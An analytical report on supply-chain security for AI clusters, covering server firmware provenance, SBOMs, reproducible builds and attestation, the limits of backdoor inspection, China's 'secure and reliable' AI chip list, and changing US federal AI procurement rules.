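# Vendor lock-in and software provenance as supply-chain controls for AI infrastructure

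## What runs in an AI cluster, and how a buyer can check it

An AI cluster is a group of servers, joined by a fast network, that trains artificial intelligence models or runs them for users. Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Cloud companies, AI developers and governments buy these clusters but write only a small part of the software that runs in them. The rest comes from dozens of companies and volunteer projects, and any of them could supply harmful code, knowingly or not.

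Buyers can control this risk in two ways. They can restrict who may supply the cluster, through approved lists, certificates and domestic-sourcing rules. Or they can check the software itself by listing its components, rebuilding it from its source code (the text that programmers write), and having the running machines report what they have loaded. How much they can check depends on what each supplier lets them see.

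### One server, from the chip up

Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, is a good example because Nvidia publishes a list of its firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that sits in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* gives version numbers for Nvidia's own GPUs and the chips that link them, and for parts from eight other companies, including Broadcom, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. The power supplies have firmware too, and Nvidia's list for an earlier release also included the network cards. Updating the firmware on the motherboard side part by part takes about 85 minutes.

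| Layer | Who typically writes or makes it | Is the source open? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs the GPU; Intel, AMD or Nvidia the main processor; foundries such as TSMC make them | No |
| Boot code | AMI or another specialist; the server maker adapts it | Mostly no |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | No |
| Network-card firmware | The card's maker, such as Nvidia, Intel or Broadcom | Mostly no |
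| Management-controller firmware | AMI or the server maker | Partly |
| Operating system | The Linux community and distributors such as Canonical and Red Hat | Yes |
| GPU driver | Nvidia | Kernel part yes, the rest no |
| Maths libraries | Nvidia (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Mostly no |
| AI framework | The PyTorch community; Google for JAX | Yes |
| Container | Nvidia, a cloud provider or the operator | Mixed |
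| Model weights | The AI developer | No source code in the usual sense |

Boot code starts the machine and loads the operating system. Server makers often license it from specialists such as AMI, which describes its boot and management firmware as fully integrated across Nvidia's Blackwell platforms, the generation that includes the B200 (AMI, 2025). The management firmware runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart, reconfigure and update a server remotely, even when the server is off. For the DGX Station, a desktop machine, AMI supplies management firmware built on the open-source OpenBMC project.

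Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined a widely used AMI management firmware without its source code. They found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working attacks from them. From the controller, they could reach the host's operating system. They reported the flaws to AMI so that it could patch them. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone had put the flaws there on purpose, but a deliberate flaw in the same place would have given an attacker the same access.

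Only part of the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, is open. Nvidia publishes the source of the kernel modules, which run in the core of the operating system, and its GPUs from Blackwell onward work only with that open version. The user-space components, which applications call, are the same closed files whichever version of the kernel modules the buyer installs. Beneath the driver, the GPU runs large closed firmware on its own processor, as the engineering site Hackaday noted in *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022).

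PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks in which researchers define and train models, are open source, but most users install ready-made binaries, the program files that a machine runs. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that these binaries may contain compromised code. A container combines the framework, its libraries and the operator's own program into one image that runs the same way on many servers, so open and closed code are packaged together. Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training data and procedure, which developers seldom publish in full.

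The layers with the most power over the machine are mostly the ones a buyer can read least. Many buyers lack even an overview. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes a survey in which 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, but they came from fields such as finance, defence and cybersecurity, where better visibility might be expected.

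### What can go wrong, and through whom

A backdoor is a hidden function, added on purpose, that gives someone access or control the owner has not agreed to. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how its maker produced it. Provenance is closed if the buyer can inspect neither the source code nor the build (the process that turns source code into a binary). The buyer can then rely only on the supplier's word, signature or certificate.

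An origin rule is a purchasing rule that admits or excludes products based on the supplier's country, its ownership or whether it is on an approved list. For example, the planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act aims to reduce reliance on suppliers based in or controlled by countries of concern, according to a Council of the EU document.

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that is costly to leave because of proprietary software, formats, hardware or contracts. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), joint guidance from the EU's member states, the Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency, describes a scenario in which a financial firm builds its scripts around the products of two security suppliers. One supplier goes bankrupt, and the other takes over its work and later raises prices. By then, the firm can't afford to rewrite its software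 and retrain its staff in order to switch. An AI operator whose code calls Nvidia's maths libraries is in a similar position, since those libraries run on Nvidia's GPUs.

A harmful component can reach a cluster by five routes, and a control that blocks one may not block another. The simplest route is a malicious supplier. *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engine electronics detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. In ordinary use, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The authorities caught this by measuring the engine's behaviour rather than by examining the chip.

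A government may be able to compel even an honest company to tamper with its products. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier, 2019) described the worry about Huawei, the Chinese network-equipment maker, as a fear that the Chinese state could in the future require it to install backdoors in the routers it sells abroad. A year earlier, Lysne had found no evidence that Huawei or any other Chinese vendor had misused its position in this way.

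A supplier can also pass on harm unknowingly after outsiders break into its systems. In another of the NIS Cooperation Group's scenarios, attackers take over the update server of a small firm that makes a management tool for a cloud provider, and the provider installs the malicious update itself. Something similar can happen to an upstream project, an open-source project from which suppliers take code. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, includes the event-stream case, in which an attacker who controlled an innocuous component published a malicious version of it without changing the public source code to match.

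The remaining threat is an insider at the operator, who needs no help from a supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a privileged employee with access to storage could alter a model's weights and leave few traces.

### Five questions for any component

Whatever the threat, a buyer can ask the same things about each layer:

1. Who supplied it?
2. What is in it?
3. Does the binary match the source?
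4. Is that binary what is running?
5. Is the source itself free of backdoors?

Origin rules deal with who supplied a component. Three technical controls deal with its contents, its build and its use.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions, suppliers and usually hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes. Nvidia publishes a bill of materials for its GB200 racks. It lists monitoring programs such as Grafana individually, but much of the firmware appears as bundles.

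A reproducible build lets a buyer check whether a binary matches its source. Anyone who repeats the build with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so if someone had tampered with the official build, the rebuilt file would not match it.

Remote attestation tests whether a machine is running that binary. The machine's hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, and another party compares the report with a list of expected hashes, called reference values. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer of the signing hardware.

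A malicious supplier could pass all three tests by putting a backdoor in the source code from the start, then listing the component truthfully, building it reproducibly and letting the machine attest it correctly. If the source is open, outsiders have a chance to find the backdoor. For closed-source software, SLSA offers no solution to a malicious producer, according to its own documentation, so the buyer is left with inspecting the product.

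### Why a clean inspection is not proof

Inspectors can read source code, take binaries apart or watch a product run. Each method can find a backdoor, but Lysne gives several reasons why none can show that a product is free of them. Much malware detection compares software with a clean sample, which a buyer who distrusts the vendor doesn't have. Clean source code can still produce a binary with a backdoor, because the build tools may add one. A product may behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engines did. An update can also change the product after inspectors have approved it.

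It is also mathematically impossible to build a backdoor detector that is right about every product. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish. If a product opens a backdoor only when some long calculation finishes, the detector would have to decide whether that calculation ever finishes, and no detector can do this for every calculation. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe.

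Lysne treats formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about programs, as the one approach that might guarantee the absence of hidden malicious functions. The supplier would ship a proof with the code, and the buyer's computer would check it. In 2018 he thought whole systems were too complex for this. The proof would have to cover the machine code as well as the source code, and he saw no way for it to cover chip manufacturing.

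Short of proof, an inspection changes the odds. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that a product has a backdoor, and let *d* be the probability that the inspection finds one if it is there. Suppose too that the inspectors never raise a false alarm. A product then passes either because it is clean, with probability 1 − *p*, or because the inspectors missed the backdoor, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these make 1 − *pd*, so the chance that a product with a clean result has a backdoor all the same is

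*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* = 2%, a figure for illustration and not an estimate for any vendor, 200 of 10,000 such products have a backdoor. If *d* = 50%, the inspectors find 100 of them and pass 9,900 products, of which 100, or about 1.0%, have a backdoor. If *d* = 5%, they find 10 and pass 9,990 products, of which 190, or about 1.9%, have a backdoor, which is barely below the original 2%.

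Repeating an inspection helps if the inspections fail independently of one another. If each has a 50% chance of detecting a problem (*d* = 50%), five inspections would bring the chance of missing it below 5%, while with *d* = 5% it would take 59. Real inspectors tend to share tools and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

At least one study has measured *d* for AI inspectors. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs and gave AI models the binaries without the source code. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, although the testers thought a skilled human could have spotted them fairly easily. In one case the model found the suspicious command in the right function but classified it as legitimate. On clean programs, the models raised false alarms 28%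 of the time.

The simple formula doesn't hold when a model raises false alarms. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later ranking on the same test, lists one model with 49% detection and 17% false alarms. With *p* at 2%, a clean verdict from that model would leave about a 1.2% chance of a backdoor, and only about one in 18 alarms would be right. Another model detected 46% with no false alarms, which is far more useful. The ranking has no models from late 2026, and newer ones may well do better, but a state agency or a chip maker would presumably also hide a backdoor better than the testers did.

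### What only origin rules reach

Some risks would remain even if inspection were perfect, and they are an argument for origin rules. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a country that has relied for years on a foreign maker of telecommunications equipment. Relations between the two governments worsen, and new laws in the supplier's country let its government intervene in contracts and change them retroactively. The supplier stops providing security updates and audit reports, citing national security, and moves sensitive data home in breach of the agreement. Trade restrictions eventually cut off the goods needed for repairs. All of this could happen even if every binary in the network matched its source.

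An origin rule is meant to anticipate that kind of conduct, based on which government can give the supplier orders, whether deliveries would continue during a dispute between states, and whether the buyer could hold anyone to account. A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over records or pay damages, but it has much less power over a company whose own government protects it. This matters more for electronics because buyers keep installing updates for years. According to Lysne, they have to judge whether a vendor will stay trustworthy for the whole life of the product.

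Origin rules are weak because few products come from a single country. Schneier argued in *Supply-Chain Security* (2018) that purely American design and manufacture was not an option, since people from dozens of countries help make every phone and computer. The DGX B200 contains parts with firmware from American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies. A supplier's nationality also doesn't protect it from intruders or compromised open-source code, and a domestic supplier may face pressure from its own government.

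The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that states promote the use of several suppliers and exclude high-risk ones where necessary. These recommendations conflict in the AI chip market, which has so few suppliers that a buyer who excludes one may become more dependent on the rest.

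## China's approved list of domestic AI chips

China is responding to this shortage of suppliers by trying to replace the foreign ones. Since May 2026, two state bodies have published lists of Chinese AI chips that they consider "secure and reliable" (*anquan kekao*, or Anke), and state buyers use these lists as a purchasing catalogue. A chip must be Chinese and pass a security test to be listed. Outsiders can see which companies pass but very little of the test itself.

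### How the evaluation works

One of the two bodies, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (中国信息安全测评中心), evaluates information security on behalf of the state, according to *软件供应链安全保障能力分级测评申请指南*, its application guide for a different service. The other, the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center, deals with technology for handling state secrets. The two centres published their first Anke results in December 2023, for main processors (CPUs), operating systems and databases, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, which reproduces a South China Morning Post report.

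A trial work guide followed on 4 March 2024. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*, evaluators consider core technology, security safeguards and sustained development across a product's whole life, from research to after-sales maintenance. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) reports that they assess the developer as well as the product. A maker that could not keep producing and repairing its chip might therefore do badly even if the chip had no security flaw.

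Companies apply voluntarily. There are two application periods a year, the centres aim to finish within 90 working days, and results are valid for three years, according to *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which cites the evaluation centre's website.

The levels run from I to III, with III the highest. An article on the Chinese trade site IT168, *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), describes what Level III covers under version 4.0 of the guide. Evaluators check whether the key steps of design, development and production took place in China, whether the maker has the rights to its technology and has disclosed known risks, and whether supplies will last. 陶 also warns against reading the level as a measure of how competitive a chip is.

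These descriptions cover what is evaluated but don't specify whether evaluators read source code, examine a chip's design files or take its firmware apart, or what other tests they use. 财政部's *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023), a notice from China's finance and industry ministries, sets more specific rules for public purchases of operating systems. Party and government bodies from township level upwards must require an operating system that meets the Anke evaluation, while other public buyers may omit this requirement.

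The standard for desktop systems also requires that the maker be able to provide the source code, that third parties be able to review it, and that it contain no malicious flaws or backdoors. The code must also be traceable and possible to reconstruct. This is fairly close to requiring a reproducible build, although the standard doesn't require a bit-for-bit identical result. Update and patch servers must be in China.

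The same notice limits what a buyer can check during bidding. A supplier needs only to sign a promise that its product meets the requirements, and the buyer may not test the product or ask for test reports. The buyer can test the product on delivery, through an accredited laboratory if necessary, and pursue the supplier for breach of contract. This should work for a missing feature, which the buyer would probably notice, but it is less useful against a backdoor.

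The notice covers only operating systems. Press accounts of the AI chip evaluation mention no equivalent standard for chips, so it is unclear from them whether chipmakers must show anyone their firmware's source code.

### The chips that passed

On 26 May 2026 the centres announced the first results in a new category, "AI training and inference chips" (inference means running a finished model). DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) reported that nine chips from seven makers passed, all at Level I. A later announcement, which 陶 reviewed in October, listed two more chips that passed.

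| Maker | Chip | Level | Announcement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 | I | No. 2, May |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 | I | No. 2, May |
| Biren | Biren 166 | I | No. 2, May |
| Hygon | DCU-3G | I | No. 2, May |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X | I | No. 2, May |
| MetaX | MXC600 | I | No. 2, May |
| Moore Threads | PH100 | I | No. 2, May |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 950 | II | No. 3, by October |
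| Kunlunxin | M100 | I | No. 3, by October |

The first list left out several well-known makers, including Cambricon (often called "China's Nvidia"), Enflame, and Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the internet company Baidu (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*). An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that each company decides whether to submit its products, so a maker's absence does not mean that its chips failed. Kunlunxin passed within months.

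The industry ministry had already added AI processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies to a separate list of approved suppliers in December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stratfor's *China* (2025). A state buyer could therefore find Cambricon on one government list but not the other.

The reported announcements list each product, its maker, its level and how long the result is valid, but they include no test reports and don't name the products that failed. The press accounts also don't explain why Huawei's Ascend 950 received Level II when the older Ascend 910 received Level I. 陶 thinks Level II makes sensitive uses possible, such as government language models and financial risk control, but adds that a chip's level does not determine whether a whole cluster is secure.

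### The rules that give the list force

The list is part of Xinchuang, short for "information technology application innovation", Beijing's long-running programme to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive systems. According to the South China Morning Post, the programme accelerated in government purchasing around 2020 and expanded after 2022 into sectors such as finance, energy and telecommunications. Its first targets included Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases, and it now extends to Nvidia's GPUs.

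Beijing's main reason for the list is that the United States can cut off supplies, and has done so several times through export controls on advanced chips. There is also a security argument. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and state media called the chip unsafe.

The press accounts cite no published purchasing rule for AI chips as explicit as the notice on operating systems. The newspaper says only that many people regard the list as the definitive catalogue for government bodies and central state-owned companies. Alibaba, one of the approved makers, owns the newspaper. Two reported measures would strengthen the list.

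In November 2025, Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel their orders. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

The report of this guidance relies on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The guidance could affect far more than government offices, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. At least one project, in a north-western province, stopped before construction began.

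The second measure is a plan for a national computing network. The Decoder article "Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips" summarises a Bloomberg report that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was drafting the plan. The network would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, and state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. At least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would have to come from domestic suppliers.

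The plan was still a draft at the time, and The Decoder's summary does not name any official who confirmed it. According to the summary, the quota would effectively shut out Nvidia and AMD. But an 80% quota would in principle still leave room for some foreign chips, depending on how officials counted it.

A week before the first chip list came out, the planning agency made a milder public commitment to guide Chinese language models to adapt to Chinese chips. Private companies have kept more freedom than state buyers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to an unnamed source in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

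### What a certificate tells a buyer

A certificate shows a buyer that the state accepts the chip's maker. At Level III, it also indicates that key parts of the work took place in China. This is useful to a ministry that fears American pressure on its suppliers, because a Chinese company is less likely than Nvidia to install something on Washington's orders or to stop sending security updates because of an American export rule.

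The certificate provides much less information about what is in the product. A buyer couldn't use the reported results to list the firmware's components, match the firmware to its source code or obtain reference values for remote attestation. Firmware also changes during the three years a result is valid, and it is unclear from accounts of the evaluation whether an update needs a new assessment.

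The centres may test all of this thoroughly and keep the details secret. But the value of a clean result depends on the inspectors' chance of finding a backdoor, and an outside buyer cannot estimate that chance from the published results.

The Chinese state is in a better position, since it oversees the centres and can presumably read their reports. It also has a strong reason to want careful tests, because its own ministries will use the chips. But it needs enough approved chips to replace the foreign ones, and failing most applicants would leave state buyers with few chips to choose from. An outsider can't tell how the centres balance these pressures.

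Foreign companies and governments may also worry that a Chinese chip maker might have to obey Beijing, a concern Beijing itself has little reason to share. An Anke certificate does not address this concern, because the state that could compel the maker also runs the evaluation. Chinese suppliers can offer foreign buyers more than a domestic certificate, as Huawei did in the past when it let British inspectors read the source code of its telecoms equipment.

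A listed Chinese CPU can still depend on technology that another country controls. 陶 points out that Hygon and Zhaoxin, another Chinese processor maker, sell CPUs based on x86, the American processor design that Intel and AMD use. Both companies have CPUs at Level II. Because these CPUs depend on x86 licences, a political dispute could affect them, and 陶 questions whether Hygon's CPUs could withstand the closer scrutiny of Level III.

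### The cost of moving to Chinese chips

A buyer that replaces Nvidia's chips also has to replace much of the software around them. PyTorch models run on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and on Huawei's Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart. Huawei can supply the code for common operations such as matrix multiplication, but many developers have written their own CUDA code to make their models faster. To switch, they must rewrite that code for CANN, check that the two versions give matching results, and tune the new one until it runs well.

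3DTested's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* reports that many public-sector programs also depend heavily on CUDA, which complicates a move to Huawei or Cambricon. 聯合新聞網 also reports high switching costs, and says the domestic chips have weaker performance and energy efficiency per chip. None of these accounts gives a figure for the cost of switching. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of an AI conference, put Huawei's accelerators roughly two generations behind the leading international chips. If so, a buyer would need more chips and more electricity for the same work.

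Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips could make the software easier to inspect. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would open the source code of most of CANN by the end of that year. It promised open interfaces rather than the full source for the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. A buyer could then read much of the code that corresponds to Nvidia's closed libraries, but would still have to trust the compiler and firmware.

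Open code would not end the dependence on Huawei either, because software written for CANN is meant for Huawei's chips. A buyer that later switched to Alibaba's or Biren's chips would probably have to adapt its programs again. The notice on operating systems deals with a similar problem by requiring each system to support five processor families, so that buyers can change processors without changing operating systems. The reports on the AI chip list mention no such requirement.

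State buyers could choose from eight approved makers by October 2026, but sales are concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in the country in 2025, or 41%. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000, nearly half of the Chinese total, so many buyers who leave Nvidia will end up with Huawei.

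All the companies on the May list also compete for production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's most advanced stable process is roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre generation, and its factories ran at over 93% of capacity in 2025. JPMorgan, cited by the South China Morning Post, also blamed low yields, meaning that too many of the chips on each silicon wafer are faulty. The bank expected demand for Chinese AI chips to grow by about 40% a year until 2030.

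Li cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic makers will meet 76% of China's demand by 2030. Even if that proves right, about a quarter would still have to come from abroad.

Events in late 2026 support Beijing's fear of a cut-off. In November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which many had rented to get around earlier controls. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot, another developer, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China". According to unnamed sources, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips.

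Those sources also said that domestic factories could not keep up with demand, and industry executives and analysts warned that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of AI models. Some of the shortage comes from the same American rules, which can also restrict foreign factories from making chips designed in China. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers in November and steered them towards much older processes.

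## United States federal purchasing rules

The United States government also favours domestic AI, but it began in 2022 by requiring software suppliers to vouch for how they developed their code. It made this optional in January 2026, and six weeks later a federal agency proposed a ban on foreign AI components. The agency dropped the proposal after industry objected, but a weaker preference for American systems has applied to many new federal AI contracts since October.

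### Promises about secure development

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, after attackers had reached government networks through an update from the software company SolarWinds. The order led to memorandum M-22-18, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in September 2022. The memorandum required agencies to obtain an attestation, a statement that a supplier followed secure development guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule covered firmware, operating systems, cloud services and applications, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. These categories include most of the software in an AI cluster.

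A companion memo, M-23-16, clarified that the attestation had to come from the producer of the finished product. Companies and volunteers whose code went into that product didn't have to sign anything. If a producer could not attest, an agency could keep using the software only if it asked OMB for more time. In March 2024, OMB and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a standard attestation form for all agencies.

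M-22-18 also required agencies to inventory the software it covered. Agencies could ask suppliers for an SBOM but were not required to.

An attestation describes a supplier's working methods, so it gives an agency little information about any particular binary. A company could follow every practice on the form and still unknowingly ship harmful code if intruders had broken into its build system, and a dishonest company could sign without following the practices. The form did set a common minimum, though, and it put each supplier's promise in writing.

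### Why the budget office changed course

On 23 January 2026, OMB replaced both memos with M-26-05. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that the earlier memos had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also argued that the old approach had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to account for the threat from insecure hardware.

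Each agency must now decide how to check its software and hardware, based on its own assessment of the risks, and must maintain an inventory of its software. It may still require the standard attestation form, or require a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a contract. The main change is that agencies no longer have to require attestation, since SBOMs were already optional.

The point about hardware is valid for buyers of AI clusters, because their servers contain a lot of closed firmware. But under M-26-05 each agency chooses its own checks, so one might commission tests of its servers' management controllers while another might ask for nothing.

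Under the memo, an agency that wants an SBOM from a cloud provider should ask for one that describes the live production environment. An SBOM based on a test system would show less about what is running, though in both cases the agency depends on the provider to write the list correctly.

SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed that attestation was a heavy burden. It argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and only had to state that it did. Its main complaint about the old rule was that it covered only some of the practices NIST recommends.

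SAFECode expects the new policy to create more paperwork if agencies write their own forms. Suppliers would have to prepare a different package for each customer, and agencies would have to use scarce expertise to draft requirements. SAFECode urged agencies to keep using NIST's framework. A single form suits large companies that already comply, so the group isn't a neutral judge. Still, it is surprising that an industry body defended a rule the government had withdrawn as too burdensome for industry. Neither Vought's criticism nor SAFECode's reply cites any measurement of whether attestation had made software safer.

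### From a preference to a ban, and back

OMB had already begun to favour domestic AI suppliers. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-22, was part of a federal push towards "American AI Systems", meaning AI developed and produced in the United States, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). The memo also set out a policy against vendor lock-in, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). As with the EU's guidance, excluding some suppliers makes it harder to avoid depending on the rest.

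The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, turned both aims into contract terms and published a first draft on 6 March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), limited contractors to American AI systems and prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

The draft did not define an AI component. If the term included hardware and ordinary software libraries, the ban would have covered nearly every American AI system as well. Nvidia's DGX B200, for example, contains foreign firmware. The ban also extended to open-source data and research, which was one reason the industry criticized it, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

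GSA had allowed only two weeks for comments. It then postponed the clause and published a second draft on 17 June, which removed the ban. Contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of language models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, describes a stricter condition under which no entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government could develop, manage or operate the model or its core components. The federal list of adversaries includes China and Russia. Incidental foreign components were acceptable, so a Japanese software library would probably have passed, while a model from a company under the Chinese government's control would not.

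The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed this move towards screening foreign ownership by risk (PSC, 2026). The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to go further and remove the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It still requires contractors to maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The systems must also be protected against foreign government control and against orders to disclose government data. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change that GSA can make before it completes formal rulemaking. Such a deviation remains in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into its regulations, as Koses explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR)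 Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026).

The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the clause generally excludes a contractor's own back-office systems. A contractor could therefore use a foreign model for its internal work without breaching these terms, although other contract rules might forbid it.

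China's state buyers have a list of chips that passed an evaluation. The GSA clause covers models and services, and contractors judge which ones meet its terms. This gives them more choice, but the duty to "maximize" is vague. A contractor could argue that no American model suited the task or the budget, and the published accounts of the clause include no threshold for settling such a dispute.

GSA gave its contracting officers stronger powers in a separate supply-chain rule. According to GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), an officer who finds a risk that the parties cannot mitigate may remove a product, refuse to extend a contract or terminate it. Possible grounds include cybersecurity problems, geopolitical threats, and foreign ownership, control or influence.

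### What contractors must disclose

The clause also changed in what it requires contractors to tell the government and how it protects an agency's ability to leave.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force since October |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made for foreign governments | Disclose whether a system was modified or configured for any compliance framework other than the US federal government's | Disclose, after due diligence, changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |
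| Portability | Open formats and interfaces; full data export; no proprietary technology that creates dependence on a vendor | Export in open or standard formats; suitable interfaces; no restrictions that materially impair migration |
| Planned change of model | 30 days' notice of a material change to the disclosed systems | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model |
| Retirement of a model | Reasonable effort to offer the successor for testing first, for 30 days (15 for a minor version) | Notice within five business days of the provider's announcement; best efforts to give access to the successor |
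| Weaker safeguards or performance | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Notice within seven days |

The March wording on disclosure covered commercial frameworks as well as foreign laws, so a contractor might have had to report ordinary adjustments made for a bank or a European customer. The final version concentrates on foreign governments. It could reveal, for example, that a developer had adapted a model to another country's censorship rules. It would be much less useful against a foreign government's secret order to install a backdoor, since that government would presumably forbid the developer to disclose it.

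Contractors often depend on others for this information. One company may develop the model, another may host it and a third may build it into an application. Legal 500 points out that the contractor is responsible even if it doesn't control the model, so it needs agreements that require its suppliers to report changes.

Attestation has returned in another form. GSA's June draft AI contract clause would have required contractors to obtain attestations from a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). OMB had withdrawn its own attestation requirement less than five months earlier. The final clause requires contractors to make best efforts to vet subcontractors, which they can show with attestations, existing audits or security certifications.

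The government can also run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Regular tests might show that a provider had replaced the model without notice, but they are a weak check for backdoors.

The March draft did not require an SBOM, hashes of the model files or remote attestation, and accounts of the final clause mention none of these. Under M-26-05, an agency could add such terms to its own contracts. Otherwise, it can rely only on the contractor's notices and its own tests to determine whether the running model is the one it approved.

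The terms on portability are more concrete, but they mostly protect data. An agency can take its documents and conversation histories to another supplier, but not the underlying model, which remains the developer's property. The government owns custom developments, but at the end of the contract the contractor must delete search indexes and the weights of any model it fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. An agency that forgets to ask for them could lose much of what it paid for. Even if it keeps them, prompts and procedures staff developed around one model may work less well with another.

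The March draft was stricter about the technology itself, prohibiting proprietary technologies that would "require additional licensing or create vendor dependencies". Few AI services could have met that condition if it were read literally, because a closed model is a proprietary technology that its users depend on.

### The exception for fully open models

A government contract binds only the companies that sign it, so federal rules often require the contractor to put the same terms into its agreements with suppliers, which lawyers call flow-down. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft extended flow-down through a language model's whole supply chain, including developers that are not party to the main contract.

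This created a problem for models that anyone can download, because their publishers may never have dealt with the government or received any of its data. Nvidia argued that such publishers could not accept the terms, so the rule would exclude their models, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which supplies a platform on which agencies use other companies' models, objected to the alternative of making it responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely.

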